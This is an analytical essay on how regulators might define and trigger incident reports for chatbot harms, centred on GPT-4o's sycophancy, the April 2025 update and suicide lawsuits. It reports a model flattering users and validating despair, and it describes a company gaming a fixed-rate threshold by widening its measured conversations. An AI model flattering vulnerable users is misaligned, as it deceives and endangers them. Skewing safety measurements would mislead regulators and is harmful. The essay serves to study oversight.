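Reddy has a good reply to Alexander, though it gives up the word "purpose". *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* defends the maxim as an often useful heuristic. In a comment that Alexander reprinted, Reddy suggested that it works best where bad outcomes come from a system's incentives rather than the difficulty of the task. Sycophancy has both causes. Nobody has found a perfect way to train a model to be both kind and honest, but a reward for thumbs-up ratings is plainly an incentive. Alexander answers that plain English can already express this by saying that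 the goal was one thing and perverse incentives produced another.

Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, offered the Catholic principle of double effect, which says when a person may knowingly cause a bad side effect. The act must be good or neutral, the person must not intend the harm and must take care to minimise it, and the good must outweigh the harm. OpenAI probably didn't intend the harm, since it would surely have preferred a model that users liked as much but that flattered them less. Its case is weaker on taking care, because before April 2025 it had no release test for a risk that its staff had discussed "for a while". So even if sycophancy was only a side effect, OpenAI was responsible for finding out how bad it was.

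Taken literally, the maxim can also work against OpenAI's critics, because it would help the company avoid filing a report. If flattery really was GPT-4o's purpose, then a flattering answer was intended performance, and no incident took place under a definition that requires a departure from what was intended.

### Why reporting can do without the answer

A reporting trigger based on harm avoids this dispute because it applies whether the behaviour was a goal, a side effect or a bug. A regulator can receive the report before debating intent.

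A jury deciding whether OpenAI was negligent, or a regulator setting a fine, will want to know what the company expected and what it was willing to accept. The remedy also depends on the cause. A developer can fix a bug once, but if the reward signal produces the behaviour, the behaviour may return with the next round of training.

A harm-based trigger will lead people to argue about causation instead. It also doesn't cover behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, or that has hurt people nobody can identify.

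### Four cases against four criteria

Definitions of an incident tend to rely on some mix of sudden change, departure from intention, realised harm and novelty. The table applies these criteria to three GPT-4o cases and one invented case. In the invented case, the share of harmful answers in conversations about suicide rises from 1% to 1.5% over six months because conversations are getting longer. The developer has released no update, and the model gives no new kind of answer.

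| Case | Sudden change | Departure from intention | Realised harm | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update | Yes, over two days | Yes, by OpenAI's account | None established | Partly, as a stronger form of a known tendency |
| GPT-4o's ordinary sycophancy | No | Disputed | Alleged in lawsuits | No |
| One user's death | The death, but not the conversations | Yes, if the chatbot encouraged it | Yes, though people may dispute the cause | Not in the behaviour |
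| Rising rate, no new behaviour | No | Disputed | Likely, but hard to trace to individuals | Only in the rate |

No case clearly meets all four criteria. The April update, which was live for less than a week, looks most like an incident but has the weakest evidence of harm. GPT-4o's ordinary sycophancy looks least like one, but the model was in ChatGPT for 21 months and, if the lawsuits are right, its ordinary behaviour caused most of the alleged harm.

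Novelty is the worst of the four criteria for deciding what to report, because it would exclude a death if someone else had already died the same way. Suddenness is not much better for chronic harm. Requiring realised harm would clearly cover the death, but a regulator would not learn that the behaviour was becoming more common until a victim came forward.

A rising rate also needs a careful definition. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the rate of badly handled conversations fell between 2024 and 2025 while their number rose, so a rule could treat the same period as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which measure it used. They call a harm "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but the outcomes for each are worse. GPT-4o could fit this category after August 2025, when OpenAI offered it only to paying subscribers, if those who stayed with it were the most attached.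 No public figures show whether this happened, but a rule based only on total numbers would miss it.

### When does an incident begin, and how many are there?

Sidhu and colleagues do not resolve when a single AI incident begins and ends, whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, or how to count harm from one model that companies deploy in many products.

The problem is older than chatbots. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It was unclear exactly when the faulty components entered the process. The end was also unclear, because some children had gone into foster care and the harm to their families continued. The editors saw a tension between treating the scandal as one event and treating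 each family as a separate incident.

Counting at two levels would let a regulator investigate one cause and still count every victim. For "variants" in the AI Incident Database, McGregor and colleagues proposed a system in which the first known case gets an incident number and each variant gets that number plus a suffix after a point. If incident 50 were a suicide after GPT-4o had validated a user's despair, later deaths of the same kind would be 50.1, 50.2 and so on.

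This would work for some of the chatbot cases but not all. Michael Lines's alleged delusion is a different kind of harm from Adam Raine's death, and Mathias Habib's last conversations were with newer models, so neither case would clearly qualify as a variant of Raine's. Someone would also have to decide whether the April update and the version that replaced it were the same system. Grouping cases too readily could hide a new fault, but the pattern would be missed if too few were grouped.

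The dates are easier to handle if a report separately records when the version was in use, when the person was talking to it, and when the injury occurred. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and that a shared identification number link the initial, follow-up and final reports. A company could then file before it had worked out the whole history.

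### Practical objections to reporting more

A reporting duty can be narrow enough for regulators to manage. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want mandatory reports on all incidents and near misses, however minor. That would be unmanageable for chatbots, because millions of people talk to them about their distress and regulators have limited staff. Bommasani and colleagues point out that lawmakers can target and adjust reporting duties, and ask for more documentation as severity increases. A duty to report deaths would produce far fewer reports. Plaintiffs' lawyers in California expect 50 or more suits, and if each led to one report, spread over a year, the regulator would receive about one a week.

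To count harmful answers, a company has to analyse some of the most private things people write. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data. The best reply is that OpenAI's software already scans messages for signs of self-harm, so reporting totals would add little intrusion. Researchers could also survey people about bad experiences. In one survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Companies would still need reports from families and users, because software misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

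Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a report that names a chatbot may mislead the public or add to a family's distress. It may be impossible to know whether a person would have lived without the chatbot. The editors of the AI Incident Database accept this but argue that similar uncertainty hasn't stopped aviation or cybersecurity reporting. A form can record doubt, as the OECD's framework does by letting a reporter describe an AI system as a direct cause or only a contributing factor. The framework also lists overreliance among the possible explanations. A regulator that waited for proof would have to wait for the courts, while other users kept talking to the same model.

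Companies may fear that reporting a death will give the family's lawyers a document to ask for. McGregor and colleagues suggest a category of report that doesn't presume an incident took place, with penalties waived for companies that disclose first and settle the classification later. They compare it to American aviation, where operators must always report accidents but generally report lesser incidents voluntarily. This would only partly solve the problem for chatbots, because a regulator can waive its own fines but can't stop a family from suing. Legislators could bar the use of reports in court, but families might then lose evidence they need. A reasonable compromise would protect the company's opinion about the cause and leave the conversations and internal records available to both sides.

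### Three possible triggers for a known behaviour

A rule that requires companies to report harm covers the deaths. Legislators could also require a report on the behaviour itself when the rate of harmful answers passes a fixed level, when that rate changes after an update, or when the company acknowledges the problem.

| Trigger | April update | Ordinary sycophancy | One death | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
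| Rate above a fixed level | Only if the rate passed the level | Yes, if above the level | No | Once it passes the level |
| Change in rate after an update | Probably | No | No | No, if no update caused it |
| Company's acknowledgement | Yes, by 2 May 2025 | Once the company admits it | Only if the company admits a link | Only if the company notices and says so |

A fixed level could require reports on a bad but stable product even if the company never admitted to a problem. But it gives companies a reason to manipulate the measurement. Suppose the level is 2%, and a company finds 300 harmful answers in 10,000 conversations about suicide, which is 3%. If it widens its definition to include another 10,000 conversations that mention suicide only in passing, and handles all of those well, the rate falls to 1.5%. The company no longer has to report, although its answers are no better. To prevent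 this, a regulator would have to write the definitions itself and check samples.

A trigger based on change is harder to manipulate in this way, because the company has to use the same measurement before and after an update. It also fits how developers work, since they already compare versions in A/B tests. But it favours companies whose rate is already high, and encourages companies to make changes in small steps. If the rule required a report only after a rise of 10%, five updates that each raised the rate by 9% would increase it by 54% without triggering a report. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Comparing each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version would mostly solve the problem of small steps.

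Acknowledgement is the easiest trigger to apply because it requires no measurement. OpenAI's posts of May and August 2025 would each have led to a report, and the attorneys general later based their demands on wording from the May post. But companies might stop writing such posts. OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of each update, and its lawyers would probably want shorter explanations if each one created a legal duty. The opposite rule, which excuses a company from reporting anything it has acknowledged, would encourage companies to publish long, vague lists of every conceivable fault.

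Legislators could tie the reporting duty to what a company's staff have found internally instead of what it publishes. That would remove the reason to keep quiet in public but give managers a reason to discourage written warnings. Compliance would also be difficult to check from outside. Sidhu and colleagues found that OpenAI's published safety framework mentions an incident response plan without giving operational details, so an outsider can't tell what finding would trigger it. Inspectors would need access to internal records, and employees who reported findings the company had left out would need protection.
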